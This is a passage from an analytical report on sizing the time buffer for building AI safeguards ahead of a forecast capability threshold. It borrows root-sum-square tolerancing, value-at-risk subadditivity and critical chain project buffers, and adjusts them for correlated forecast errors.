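Pooling margins by root sum square requires the errors to be random. A factory would break this condition if someone deliberately picked the worst parts for one assembly. The closest equivalent in forecasting is a team that wants to keep a launch date and picks the convenient estimate each time it has a choice. Its errors will line up in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance.

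The errors must be independent for pooling to work, which Scholz calls probably the most essential cornerstone of the method. Pooling gives a shorter buffer because some errors run early while others run late, and errors with a common cause don't offset each other. Independence is a reasonable assumption for parts from different machines, but a doubtful one for several parts from the same machine, or when heat expands all the parts together. METR's estimates of the current level and of the doubling time are somewhat like parts from one machine, because both are based on the same set of tasks.

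Pooling margins by root sum square requires each error to average zero. If a machine always cuts slightly too long, pooling won't cancel the error. The same is true of a forecast based on a test that always understates a model's capabilities.

Finally, the planner has to know how many standard deviations each margin represents. A factory can find this out by measuring a sample of parts, but a forecaster usually has only a team's statement that its margin is a 95% margin.

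Variances of independent errors add whatever shape the errors have, but going from the pooled standard deviation to a 95% buffer requires the total to follow a bell curve, at least roughly. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent errors is close to a bell curve even if the individual errors are not. Scholz points out that this fails when a few errors are so large that they dominate the total. In the running example, model error accounts for 36/49 of the variance, or 73%, so the total will have roughly the same shape as the model error, which may not be a bell curve.

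A wrong assumption about the shape of the error distribution affects extreme percentiles most. In an example from Scholz, a normal distribution implies 99.73% coverage when the true figure may be only 98%. A developer should therefore trust a buffer pooled at 99% confidence less than one pooled at 95%.

### Which margin to shrink

If a developer adds the margins, cutting any one of them by a month shortens the buffer by a month, but if it pools them by root sum square, the largest margin affects the buffer far more than the others.

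| Change to the example | Added buffer | Pooled buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 7.0 months |
| Remove input uncertainty (2 months) | 9 | 6.7 |
| Remove evaluation noise (3 months) | 8 | 6.3 |
| Halve model error (6 months to 3) | 8 | 4.7 |

Removing evaluation noise and halving model error each shorten the added buffer by 3 months. Removing evaluation noise shortens the pooled buffer by 0.7 months, while halving model error shortens it by 2.3. For small changes, each month cut from a margin shortens the pooled buffer by about the margin divided by the buffer, which is 0.86 months for model error, 0.43 for evaluation noise and 0.29 for input uncertainty.

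Better testing shortens the buffer less when margins are pooled than when they are added. METR's larger set of tasks cut the margin for evaluation noise from 5.9 months to 3.5, which shortens an added buffer by 2.4 months. If the other margins are 2 and 6 months, the pooled buffer falls by only 1.4 months, from 8.6 to 7.2. Each further month cut from the noise margin would shorten the pooled buffer by less.

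The developer should therefore look first at model error, even though it is the hardest to reduce. The 6-month margin is based on a 1-in-8 chance that progress is at least as fast as the fastest credible trend. If new evidence cut that chance to 1 in 20, the margin would fall to 4.2 months and the pooled buffer to 5.5 months, a larger reduction than a perfect test would give.

The cheapest set of tolerances also depends on whether the designer adds or pools. Chase finds it from the cost of tightening each part a little. A designer who adds has to cut the tolerance on the longest part from 8 thousandths of an inch to about 2.5. A designer who pools can leave it at about 8 and loosen the tolerances on two small parts from 2 thousandths to 6.4, because small tolerances have little effect on a pooled total. A forecaster who pools can likewise accept a rough estimate of a small source of error.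 If the 2-month margin for input uncertainty were really 3 months, the buffer would be 7.3 months instead of 7.

### Why plain pooling proved too optimistic

Factories that pooled tolerances found that more assemblies failed to fit than the formula predicted. Scholz describes several causes, including that measurements of real parts often didn't follow a bell curve and that machines were rarely centred exactly on the design size. *Statistical Tolerancing as it Relates to Quality Control and the Designer* (Bender, 1968) had already noted that pooling involves "some unrealistic assumptions", and described a third method whose results fall between those of adding and pooling.

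The usual remedy is to multiply the pooled total by an *inflation factor*. Bender used 1.5. According to Scholz, he chose it mainly because machine operators, when asked what tolerance they can hold, usually give about two thirds of the true spread, and multiplying by 1.5 corrects for that. The subtitle of Bender's 1968 paper, "6 times 2.5 = 9", seems to be an example. Six tolerances of 2.5 add to 15 and pool to 6.1, and 1.5 times 6.1 is 9.2.

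Other factors come from the shape of the error distribution. If a part is equally likely to be anywhere within its tolerance T (a uniform distribution), its standard deviation is T/√3, so three standard deviations are 1.73T. An engineer who pools assumes that three standard deviations equal T, so the factor is 1.73. Scholz lists 1.22 for a triangular distribution, which has more parts near the middle, and 1.5 for an elliptical one. Some published factors have little justification. One author introduced a factor of 1.6 with the words "Without going deeply into a mathematical analysis".

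A forecaster shouldn't copy the factor of 1.73, which converts a hard limit into three standard deviations. Multiplying the example's 7 months by it gives 12.1 months, but the error could not exceed 11 months if the margins really were hard limits. The bell curve is inaccurate that far out when there are only three sources. A buffer for 95% confidence needs 1.645 standard deviations rather than 3, so for uniform errors with hard limits the factor is 1.645/√3 = 0.95, and the buffer is 6.7 months.

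Bender's factor carries over better, since forecasters can understate their uncertainty just as machine operators do. If each team in the running example reports two thirds of its true 95% margin, the pooled buffer should be 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 months. The 7-month buffer then gives only 86% coverage. Adding the reported margins gives an 11-month buffer with about 96% coverage, so in this case the teams' overconfidence offsets almost all the extra caution from adding.

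The factor can differ by source, and Scholz gives a version of the formula in which each tolerance has its own factor inside the square root. Applying 1.5 only to model error, where the evidence is thinnest, gives √(3² + 2² + 9²) = 9.7 months. Applying it only to the other two margins gives 8.1 months. Some factors can come from data. For example, the 14% widening of METR's intervals in the LessWrong analysis amounts to a factor of 1.14 for evaluation noise.

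Multiplying the pooled total by a fixed factor makes less sense when there are few sources of error. With two equal margins, 1.5 times the pooled total is more than their sum.

### When added margins are too short

Adding margins covers the worst case when the margins are hard limits. It also does so for jointly normal errors at any confidence level from 50% up, even if the errors are perfectly correlated. But for percentile margins in general, the sum can be too short.

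Suppose that a forecast can go wrong in two rare and unrelated ways. A research breakthrough could speed up progress, or the danger could begin at a much lower level of capability than the developer assumed. Each has a 4% chance of bringing the crossing forward by 12 months and otherwise has no effect. Each source therefore has a 95% margin of zero, and the buffer is zero whether the developer adds the margins or pools them. But the chance that neither error happens is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.2%, which is below the developer's 95% target. The developer needs a buffer of 12 months to reach it.

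The example adapts one by the economist Kevin Dowd in *VaR VS. EXPECTED TAIL LOSS*, published in GlobalCapital. Value at risk (VaR) is the percentile that banks use to measure possible losses, and it works the same way as a margin here. Dowd considers two independent bets, each with a 4% chance of losing £100. Each bet has a 95% value at risk of zero, but together they have a 95% value at risk of £100.

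Researchers in finance have studied how often this happens. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, proved that adding is safe for most assets at sufficiently extreme percentiles, even when large losses are much more common than a bell curve predicts. The result also held in their simulations, except for errors with values so extreme that they have no well-defined average, and for assets that barely move most of the time but occasionally jump, such as a currency whose fixed exchange rate is sometimes devalued. They warned that the result may also fail at less extreme percentiles.

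A forecast can have the same problem as the fixed currency if progress follows a steady trend for years and then jumps. A higher confidence level can help. At 99%, each source in the example has a margin of 12 months, and the sum of 24 is more than enough. But no level is safe in every case. Hofert and McNeil (2015), in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables*, found that counterexamples exist for any confidence level, using losses that either happen or don't. At 99%, two sources that each have a 0.9% chance of a loss would be a counterexample.

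*VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) proved a broader result for errors that can't fall below zero, which in a forecast are errors that can only bring the crossing forward. Unless such errors always rise and fall together, adding their margins gives too small a buffer for at least one confidence level, but that level may have no practical importance. For example, if two independent errors are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12 months, adding their 20% margins gives only 8% coverage, but adding their 95% margins gives 99.5%.

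Rare jumps also matter when the other errors are ordinary. Adding one of the 4% risks to the running example leaves the buffers at 7 and 11 months, because the risk's 95% margin is zero. If the other errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the jump, coverage falls from 95% to about 92% for the 7-month buffer and from 99.5% to 97% for the 11-month buffer. Restoring 95% coverage takes a buffer of nearly 9 months.

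The remedy is to leave rare jumps out of the list of margins, write down the probability and size of each jump, and calculate the coverage with and without it, as in the last example. Dowd recommends a different measure, *expected tail loss*, the average loss in the worst cases. In the two-source example, the average error in the worst 5% of cases is 9.6 months for each source and 12.4 months for the two together, so adding the averages is safe. Dowd shows that this holds in general. But a developer needs a start date with a known chance of being early enough, and an average doesn't provide one.

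### Which rule to use

Pooling two equal margins makes the buffer 29% shorter than adding them, and pooling four makes it 50% shorter. Pooling saves less time when there are only two or three sources of error, and their total is less likely to follow a bell curve. Adding is the natural choice for errors with hard limits. For example, if a developer tests its models every three months, its newest result is never more than three months old. Most sources of forecast error have no such limit.

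PTC notes that engineers often have to use the worst-case method, which adds the margins, for critical connections between parts. This protects a factory because inspectors can reject a part that exceeds its tolerance. In a forecast, the harm a miss would do is a better reason to raise the confidence level than to switch from root sum square to adding. In Chase's shaft example, once the cost of scrapped assemblies is included, the cheapest design is one where 95.8% of assemblies fit. If the cost of setting up the machines doubles, each scrapped assembly wastes more money, and the best share rises to 97.6%. Nobody can measure the harm from a missed capability threshold so exactly, but greater harm likewise justifies a higher confidence level.

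The best reason to add margins is a lack of evidence that the errors are independent. To justify pooling, a team should be able to name the cause of each error and explain why the causes are separate. It can do that for chance in the selection of test questions and the delivery dates of chips, but not easily for two errors that both depend on how well researchers understand AI progress. If a team can't explain why two errors should be unrelated, it should add their margins until it can.

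## What project planning learned from pooled buffers

Since the late 1990s, project planners have argued about the same choice the developer in the running example faces: whether to set time aside in many small margins or in one buffer. Their errors, like a forecaster's, are measured in time. Their tests of the two arrangements, mostly in simulations, favour pooling, but the projects tested had many more sources of error than a capability forecast has.

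### One buffer at the end of the chain

In a conventional plan, each person estimates how long a task will take and adds some safety time, and the planner strings the padded estimates together. Eliyahu Goldratt argued in his business novel *Critical Chain* (1997) that this wastes most of the safety time. *Critical chain project management* (Grant and Gergely, 2012), a review of 38 journal articles, sets out his reasons. People base their estimates on bad past experiences, each level of management adds a little more, and everyone pads further because they expect their estimates to be cut. They then lose the extra time by starting at the last minute or by switching between tasks. Delays pass from one task to the next, but time gained by finishing early is mostly lost.

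Goldratt's method, critical chain planning, changes the plan as follows:

1. Cut each estimate to a length that the task has about an even chance of meeting.
2. Find the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, either because one needs the result of another or because the same people do both. This *critical chain* sets the length of the project.
3. Put part of the safety time back as a single *project buffer* after the last task in the chain.

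Side chains get smaller *feeding buffers* at the points where they join the critical chain. Individual tasks have no deadlines. Each person starts when the previous task is finished and hands the work on as soon as it is done. Overruns use up days in the buffer, and early finishes add days back.

### Two rules for the size of the buffer

Goldratt's rule, which planners call *cut-and-paste*, sets the project buffer at half the safety time removed from the critical chain. Some planners use half the length of the shortened chain instead. The two rules give the same buffer when the safe estimates are twice as long as the short ones.

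The *root square error method* applies the pooling rule from the previous section, using the safety time removed from each task as that task's margin. The cut-and-paste method adds these margins and halves the sum.

Suppose that every task in a chain takes 5 days, or 10 days with safety time included.

| Tasks in the chain | Length with safety in every task | Shortened chain | Cut-and-paste buffer | Root square error buffer |
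|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 5 days | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

For equal tasks, the cut-and-paste buffer grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the pooled buffer grows with its square root, so the two are the same size at four tasks. Herroelen and Leus (2000), in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, point out that under cut-and-paste a two-year project could end up with a one-year buffer.

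The two buffers also differ in coverage. Suppose each task has a 90% chance of finishing within 10 days, and task durations are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 5 days. The root square error buffer then gives 90% coverage for any number of tasks, while the cut-and-paste buffer gives 74% for one task, 90% for four and 99.5% for sixteen.

The root square error method can also overstate the coverage of a pooled buffer. In an early version, Newbold assumed that a safe estimate lies about two standard deviations above the average, so that pooling would produce a buffer of two standard deviations, or about 98% coverage on a bell curve. Herroelen and Leus found that for the lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve on which a task can overrun by much more than it can finish early, the 90% estimate typically lies between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Pooling 90%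 margins gives a buffer with roughly 90% coverage, not 98%.

### What the simulations found

Herroelen and Leus tested the two rules on the Patterson problems, a standard set of 110 test projects. The projects have 7 to 51 tasks each, and 53 of them have 22 or fewer, according to *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling* (Tukel and Rom, 2006). Herroelen and Leus drew each task's duration at random from a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average. They combined the two sizing rules with four other scheduling choices to make 32 combinations, and ran each combination five times on every project, for a total of 17,600 runs.

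They measured the gap between the date promised before work began and the date the simulated project finished. By this measure, cut-and-paste could seriously overestimate the buffer, and the advantage of the root square error method grew with the number of tasks. This gap shows excess length, but not how often projects finished on time.

The result also depends on whether the plan uses average or median durations. Herroelen and Leus used averages, whereas Goldratt recommended medians, and on a lognormal curve with this much spread the median is 20% to 38% below the average. Take a chain whose tasks each have a standard deviation equal to their average. The medians add up to 71% of the average total, and adding a buffer of half that length puts the promised date at only 106% of the average total. If the plan uses averages, the promised date is at 150% of the average total. Cut-and-paste is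 therefore very cautious in their experiment but could be much too short in the form that Goldratt proposed. In a separate test, Herroelen and Leus found that averages gave the safest estimates, because the averages of the tasks add up to the average of the whole chain, which generally isn't true of medians. The same reason applies to forecasts.

**On-time delivery in one project.** *A Comparison of Buffer Sizing Techniques in the Critical Chain Method* (Slusarczyk, Kuchta and colleagues, 2013) measured how often a buffer was too short. It used a finished project that had put local government services online in the Wrocław district of Poland. The project had 16 tasks, six of them in a critical chain of 22 weeks. The project team estimated optimistic, expected and pessimistic durations, and the study drew 2,000 random durations for each task to compare eight ways of sizing the buffers. The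 table shows five of these methods.

| Sizing method | Project buffer | Runs that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| Root square, one standard deviation | 4.12 weeks | 6.45% |
| Root square error, two standard deviations | 6.64 | 0.20% |
| Root square error, larger assumed standard deviations | 11.29 | 0.00% |
| Cut-and-paste | 13.21 | 0.00% |
| Adjusted for how busy the staff are | 16.97 | 0.00% |

The cut-and-paste method needed a buffer twice as long as the standard root square error method's to eliminate the last 0.2% of overruns. The three root square methods use the same formula and differ only in how many standard deviations they allow, so choosing among them means choosing a confidence level.

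To make that choice, Slusarczyk and colleagues put fictitious prices on both kinds of mistake. For a cautious manager, a week of lateness cost 80 times as much as a week of buffer, and the 6.64-week buffer was cheapest. For a manager more willing to take risks, lateness cost 20 times as much, and the 4.12-week buffer was cheapest.

Another week of buffer is worth adding as long as the chance of needing it is greater than the cost of a buffer week divided by the cost of a late week. If a late week costs 20 times as much as a buffer week, the best buffer has 95% coverage, and if it costs 80 times as much, the best buffer has 98.75%. A developer who chooses 95% in the running example in effect treats a month without safeguards as 20 times as bad as starting a month early. Choosing 99% implies a ratio of 100, which may be closer to what people believe about a threshold for biological weapons.

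The same study has some evidence for pooling buffers. At first, several feeding buffers were longer than the gaps available for them and pushed back the critical chain. Slusarczyk and colleagues capped these buffers, moved the excess into the project buffer and split one feeding buffer in two. With the standard root square error method, the time added to the plan fell from 7.90 weeks to 6.64 and the share of late runs fell from 9.95% to 0.20%, though the split may account for part of the gain.

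*An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling* (Tukel, Rom and Eksioglu, 2006) focuses on feeding buffers. It uses the Patterson problems, a set of test projects, to compare the two usual sizing rules with two new ones and with no buffer. One new rule takes account of how busy the staff are, and the other of how many links there are between tasks. Both gave smaller buffers than the usual rules and still protected the completion date sufficiently. In the Wrocław project, however, the rule based on busy staff produced the longest buffer of all eight, so a rule that does well on a set of test projects can evidently do badly on a particular one.

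*Critical chain buffer sizing* (Tenera, 2008) compared three ways of sizing buffers in schedules for 15 networks of 30, 60 or 120 tasks: cut-and-paste, root square error, and a simulation meant to give 95% confidence. Cut-and-paste generally produced the largest project buffers and the simulation the smallest. With all three methods, some of the project buffer was always left over. Tenera suggested sizing the project buffer only after the feeding buffers are in place, to avoid covering some of the same delays twice.

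Shurrab and Abbasi (2016), in *Buffer Sizing Methods to Compare Critical Chain Project Management with Critical Path*, generated 120 random projects and compared critical chain plans with conventional ones. Plans with root square buffers were 13% shorter on average, and plans with cut-and-paste buffers were about 2% longer. The standard deviation of the 13% saving was 21, so a fair number of projects probably gained nothing. The comparison covered planned duration and cost, which can't show whether a project would finish on time.

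Several researchers have since proposed more elaborate rules. She, Chen and Hall, in *Buffer Sizing in Critical Chain Project Management with Network Decomposition*, tested theirs against five older methods on one real project and 90 generated ones of 150 tasks each. They concluded that their procedure estimated project length more accurately and that earlier methods typically give buffers that are too large. Marek-Kołodziej and Łapuńka (2024) worry instead that most rules don't guarantee a 90% chance of finishing on time, and say that their own formula does. In their worked calculation, a path of 481 time units shrinks to 243.5 without safety time and then gets a buffer of 216, so the final plan is less than 5% shorter than the original. In both papers, as in those by Tenera and by Tukel, Rom and Eksioglu, the researchers report that their own new method does best.

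The simulations by Herroelen and Leus and by Slusarczyk and colleagues drew each task's duration separately, so they assume the independence that pooling needs and don't test whether real errors have it. Herroelen and Leus also centred the random durations on the planned ones, which leaves out the persistent lateness that Leach and Trietsch later studied. The simulations are good evidence on the arithmetic of the two rules, but much weaker evidence on how either rule performs when delays share a cause, such as a staff shortage that delays five tasks.

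### Evidence from real projects

Grant and Gergely found only two reasonably thorough studies of critical chain planning in a working organisation among the 38 articles they reviewed. At Warner Robins Air Logistics Center in Georgia, which overhauls C-5 transport aircraft for the US Air Force, planners cut the total project time to half the original estimate and put half of the cut back as a buffer. The centre could then take on more work. At an oil refinery in Falconara Marittima, Italy, planners sized the buffers by combining the risks along each chain. Completion dates were more reliable than in a similar, conventionally planned maintenance shutdown at the same plant a year earlier.

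One site used a cut-and-paste buffer and the other a buffer based on combined risk, but their work was so different that comparing their results wouldn't show which rule is better. The gains could also come from other parts of the method, since both organisations changed how people worked as well as where they kept the safety time.

*Using Games and Simulations to Overcome Two Obstacles* (Huang, 2011), a doctoral thesis from Taiwan, separated the two effects by comparing critical chain planning with conventional planning in a simulation that left out bad working habits such as starting late. Critical chain projects were not significantly faster on average, but their planned dates were more reliable. This is the most useful result for a forecaster, who wants only a reliable date and has no working habits to correct.

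### What carries over to a capability forecast

Forecasters can copy the practice of keeping a single buffer with a single owner. Each team gives the planner its best estimate and its margin separately. The evaluations team reports the time horizon it measured, without rounding it up to be safe, and the forecasting team reports the pace it expects. The planner combines the margins and manages the combined buffer.

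Buffer time that one source of error doesn't use can then cover another. Suppose that, in the running example, model error brings the crossing forward by 6.5 months, half a month more than its margin. Evaluation noise brings it forward by another 1.5 months, and slower growth in inputs delays it by 1. The crossing comes 7 months early, and the pooled buffer of 7 months is just enough. If each team had built its margin into its own estimate, the planner would have received a forecast of about 1 month instead of 12, with no way to tell how much of the difference was margin.

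Critics of critical chain planning accept its use of buffers. In *Critical Chain Project Scheduling*, Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester (2001) call the idea sound and object mainly to how the method builds the underlying plan. They scheduled one small project with several software packages and got lengths of 7, 8 and 9 periods. Adding buffers half as long as each schedule gave promised finish dates ranging from period 11 to period 14. A developer's choice between trend lines has a similar effect on a forecast, and giving the buffer a single owner doesn't make that choice easier.

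### Where the analogy fails

A forecast has about three sources of error, and they are unequal. This reverses the main finding about cut-and-paste. Half the sum of the margins is longer than the pooled buffer only if

(sum of the margins)² / (sum of their squares) > 4

The left side can never be larger than the number of sources, so with three sources or fewer, cut-and-paste always gives a shorter buffer than pooling. In the running example, the left side is 121/49 (about 2.5). The cut-and-paste buffer is 5.5 months, which gives about 90% coverage instead of 95%. A developer who adopted cut-and-paste because of its reputation for excessive caution would be less protected than it intended.

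The version that sets the buffer at half the planned length is worse, because the buffer shrinks as the threshold gets closer but the margin needed for evaluation noise doesn't. A crossing 12 months away gets a 6-month buffer, which looks reasonable, but one 4 months away gets only 2 months, less than the 3 months needed for evaluation noise alone.

When a plan has many similar tasks, one bad estimate also has little effect on the pooled buffer. If one of the sixteen tasks in the earlier example needs a margin of 10 days instead of 5, the buffer should be 21.8 days rather than 20. In the capability forecast, by contrast, if the margin for model error should be 12 months instead of 6, the buffer should be 12.5 months rather than 7.

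Goldratt's explanation of padding doesn't carry over to measurement error either. The error from an unlucky choice of test tasks doesn't grow because a planner has allowed 3 months for it. A margin calculated from METR's confidence interval contains no extra time added for fear that a manager will cut the estimate, so cutting that margin removes real protection. The explanation is weak even for projects. Grant and Gergely cite a 2003 critique by Raz and colleagues, who objected that nobody had shown scientifically that all task owners overestimate and then use up the extra time. Bender's machine operators made the opposite error, claiming tighter tolerances than they could hold. Neither task owners nor machine operators are a reliable guide to how AI forecasters set margins by judgment.

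The behavioural argument does apply to the team that builds the safeguards, because the 4-month build is an ordinary project with tasks, staff and a deadline. If managers tell the team that the plan includes 7 months of buffer, some members may start late or let the work expand, using up time that was meant to cover forecast errors. Someone outside the team should therefore own the buffer, and the team should start on the planned date and work to the 4-month estimate.

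The build can also overrun, which the running example leaves out. If the build time has a 95% margin of 2 months, independent of the forecast errors, the planner can add that margin to the pool. The buffer then grows from 7 months to √(7² + 2²) = 7.3 months, whereas a separate reserve for the build would bring the total to 9 months.

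## Allowing for errors that move together

Errors with a common cause offset each other less than independent errors do, so a developer who pools them as if they were independent gets less protection than it planned. The *correlation* between two errors, written ρ, measures how strongly they move together. At 0 they have no tendency to move together, at 1 they rise and fall in fixed proportion, and at −1 one always rises when the other falls.

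### The general formula

The pooling rule leaves out the product of each pair of errors, which averages zero when the errors are independent. For errors that move together, the product averages their *covariance*, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Kharoufeh and Chandra (2002), in *Statistical tolerance analysis for non-normal or correlated normal component characteristics*, give the version that engineers use for machined parts, with a covariance term for every pair. For three margins in months at the same confidence level, it becomes:

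buffer² = T₁² + T₂² + T₃² + 2ρ₁₂T₁T₂ + 2ρ₁₃T₁T₃ + 2ρ₂₃T₂T₃

If every correlation is 0, the last three terms are zero and the formula reduces to root sum square. If every correlation is 1, the right-hand side equals (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)², so the buffer is the plain sum. Pooling and adding are therefore special cases of the same formula when the errors jointly follow bell curves.

In the running example, the squares add up to 49 and the pairwise products to 36. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the buffer is √(49 + 72ρ).

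| Common correlation | Buffer needed for 95% coverage | Coverage of a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 months | 95% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 89% |
| 1 | 11.0 | 85% |

The developer wanted a buffer that would be too short once in 20 forecasts. The 7-month buffer is too short about once in 9 forecasts if the correlation is 0.5, and about once in 7 if it is 1. A developer who starts work today has 8 months of buffer, which is enough only if the common correlation is no higher than about 0.2.

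Correlation widens the spread of the total without moving its middle. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guide, includes a simulation of the cost of producing an airframe. A correlation of 90% between related costs left the middle estimate at $2.61 billion but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. Correlation likewise changes the buffer but leaves the forecast crossing date at 12 months.

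Ignoring correlation also lets a team shorten its buffer just by splitting up its errors. The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, which the US Defense Department and NASA published in 2014, gives the example of a fuel bill with a standard deviation of 25% of its average. An analyst who splits the bill into a morning and an afternoon fill-up at the same station, and treats the two as independent, gets a standard deviation of only 18%. Similarly, if a forecaster splits the 6-month margin for model error into two 3-month halves that always move together, and pools them as independent, the buffer falls from 7 months to 5.6 even though the forecast is no more accurate.

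### Links between the current level and the trend

Suppose a developer has tested ten models at two-month intervals, and horizons really double every 4 months. By chance, the newest model scores half a doubling too low, so the developer believes that 3.5 doublings remain when the true number is 3. The low score also flattens the fitted trend line, which lengthens the estimated doubling time to 4.23 months. The developer forecasts that horizons will reach the threshold in 3.5 × 4.23 = 14.8 months, but they reach it in 12. Of the 2.8-month error, 2 months come from overestimating the number of doublings left and 0.8 from overestimating the doubling time.

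A score that is too high does the reverse, making the model look more advanced and progress look faster, so the crossing comes later than forecast. The two errors therefore have a positive correlation. If every score has an independent error of the same typical size, the correlation for n evenly spaced models is

ρ = √(3(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

The correlation between the two errors is 0.63 for five models, 0.50 for ten and 0.37 for twenty. The developer can reduce the noise in the current level by reading it from the fitted line instead of using the newest score, but this raises the correlation to about 0.84 for ten models.

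These figures apply only to the part of the pace error that comes from fitting the line. Most of the uncertainty about next year's budget, for example, is unrelated to test scores. If noise in the scores accounts for half the variance of the pace error, the correlation for ten models falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

The choice of trend depends on the same scores. Suppose that a benchmark has too few long tasks and happens to understate the best recent models. Their current level then looks too low, and recent progress looks slower than it was, so the forecaster is more likely to reject the fastest trend. With METR's figures, that choice moves the forecast by about 4 months. This ties evaluation noise to model error, the two largest margins in the example. (If the benchmark understates every new model, the error is a bias, and a correlation won't correct it.)

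### Links between inputs and AI research

Growth in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency is also related. Developers need computing power to test new algorithms, and successful models bring in money to buy more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. Unexpectedly high spending can therefore speed up growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency.

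In the running example, this link is inside the 2-month margin for input uncertainty. If the developer got that margin by pooling two errors of 1.4 months each as if they were independent, but they always move together, the margin should be 2.8 months. This raises the total buffer only from 7 months to 7.3.

AI systems that help with AI research create a less predictable link between errors. Faster growth in inputs brings better models sooner, and those models speed up research, which bends the trend upwards. An error in forecasting the inputs then causes an error in the forecast shape of the trend.

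Cunningham and colleagues measure this feedback with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of AI capability on new progress × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

If, to use invented values, the effect of past progress is 0.5, the effect of capability is 0.6 and the effect of algorithms is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. When algorithms become 10% more efficient, each month's improvement is about 8% larger, but the base is 10% larger, so the growth rate falls by about 2% unless the developer adds staff or computing power.

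Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They also see ample evidence that this effect has been growing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

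A buffer can be too short well before that point, because the two errors are linked whenever AI capability has any effect on research. An estimate of 9% means the link already exists, and a rising figure means past data will understate its strength.

Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback can become. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge it further. METR's explanation of the speed-up at Anthropic supports a strong link, while Imas and Garicano's suggests a weaker one.

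*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason why the link might stay weak. In its model, research tasks are complements, so extra output on one task can't fully make up for a shortage on another. Better AI does more research per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. While that share remains large, human work limits total research output. According to the paper, computing power for experiments could also be a bottleneck, though its model leaves this out.

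AI companies have most of the data that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest unknowns as how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outside forecasters have to guess these figures, though a developer can look up its own.

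The table shows how much each link matters if the other two pairs are independent.

| Pair of errors | Shared cause | Buffer at 0.3 | Buffer at 0.5 | Buffer at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise and input uncertainty | one noisy score changes both level and pace | 7.3 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Input uncertainty and model error | AI speeds up AI research | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Evaluation noise and model error | one benchmark supplies the level and the choice of trend | 7.7 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

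Even a perfect correlation between errors in the inputs and in the shape of the trend adds only 1.5 months to the pooled buffer. The dispute over feedback matters more for its effect on the model-error margin. If strong feedback justified a margin of 9 months instead of 6, the pooled buffer would grow by 2.7 months even with no correlation.

### Estimating correlation from little evidence

**Refitting on resampled data.** A developer that has its own test results can measure the link between level and pace with the same kind of bootstrap that METR uses for its intervals:

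1. Resample the tasks and attempts.
2. Recalculate every model's score and refit the trend.
3. Record the current level, the doubling time and the crossing date.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, then calculate the correlation between the levels and the doubling times.

The developer can also skip estimating the correlation and take one margin for both errors from the spread of the crossing dates. The handbook similarly recommends that analysts put uncertainty on a cost curve as a whole, not on its starting value and slope separately, when one set of data determines both.

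Resampling can't reveal a cause that hasn't yet affected the data, such as a future speed-up in research. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. Kharoufeh and Chandra estimated the distribution of the sum of two correlated dimensions from only 50 simulated pairs. Their estimates passed a standard statistical test, even though the largest gaps between the estimated and true cumulative probabilities were 7 to 8 percentage points. If a gap that large fell near the 95th percentile, a developer couldn't tell 95% coverage from 88%.

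Past forecasts help even less, because there are so few of them. If ten forecasts showed a correlation of 0.5 between two errors, the true value could plausibly be from −0.2 to 0.86. With 50 forecasts, the range would still be 0.26 to 0.68.

GAO describes a way to account for shared causes without estimating correlations pair by pair. The analyst lists the risks and assigns each one to every cost it affects, so a risk that occurs in the simulation changes all of those costs together.

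A forecaster can do this by hand. Suppose that the effect of AI on research, at its 95% level, would bring the crossing forward by 1 month through the inputs and by 3 months through the shape of the trend. These have the same cause, so they add up to a 4-month margin of their own. The rest of the input margin is √(2² − 1²) = 1.7 months, and the rest of the model-error margin is √(6² − 3²) = 5.2. The four margins are now independent, and the buffer is

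√(3² + 1.7² + 5.2² + 4²) = 7.4 months

The general formula gives the same buffer if input uncertainty and model error have a correlation of 0.25. A research team will find it easier to argue about the 1-month and 3-month figures than about a correlation.

Few people have an intuition for correlations, but experts can more easily estimate how likely the trend is to prove steeper than expected if inputs grow faster than expected. For errors that follow bell curves, an answer of p converts to a correlation of ρ = sin(π(p − ½)), with the angle in radians. An answer of 50% means a correlation of 0, 60% means about 0.3, 67% about 0.5 and 86% about 0.9.

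Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The handbook cites research in which their ranges rarely covered 60% of the possible uncertainty and never more than 70%, and it advises analysts to treat such a range as a 70% interval. The upper end is then an 85% margin. If a team has labelled it 95%, the true 95% margin is about 1.6 times as large, close to Bender's factor of 1.5 for machine operators. An expert's range for a correlation probably needs widening too. Even a range of 0.2 to 0.5, applied to all three pairs, gives buffers from 8.0 to 9.2 months.

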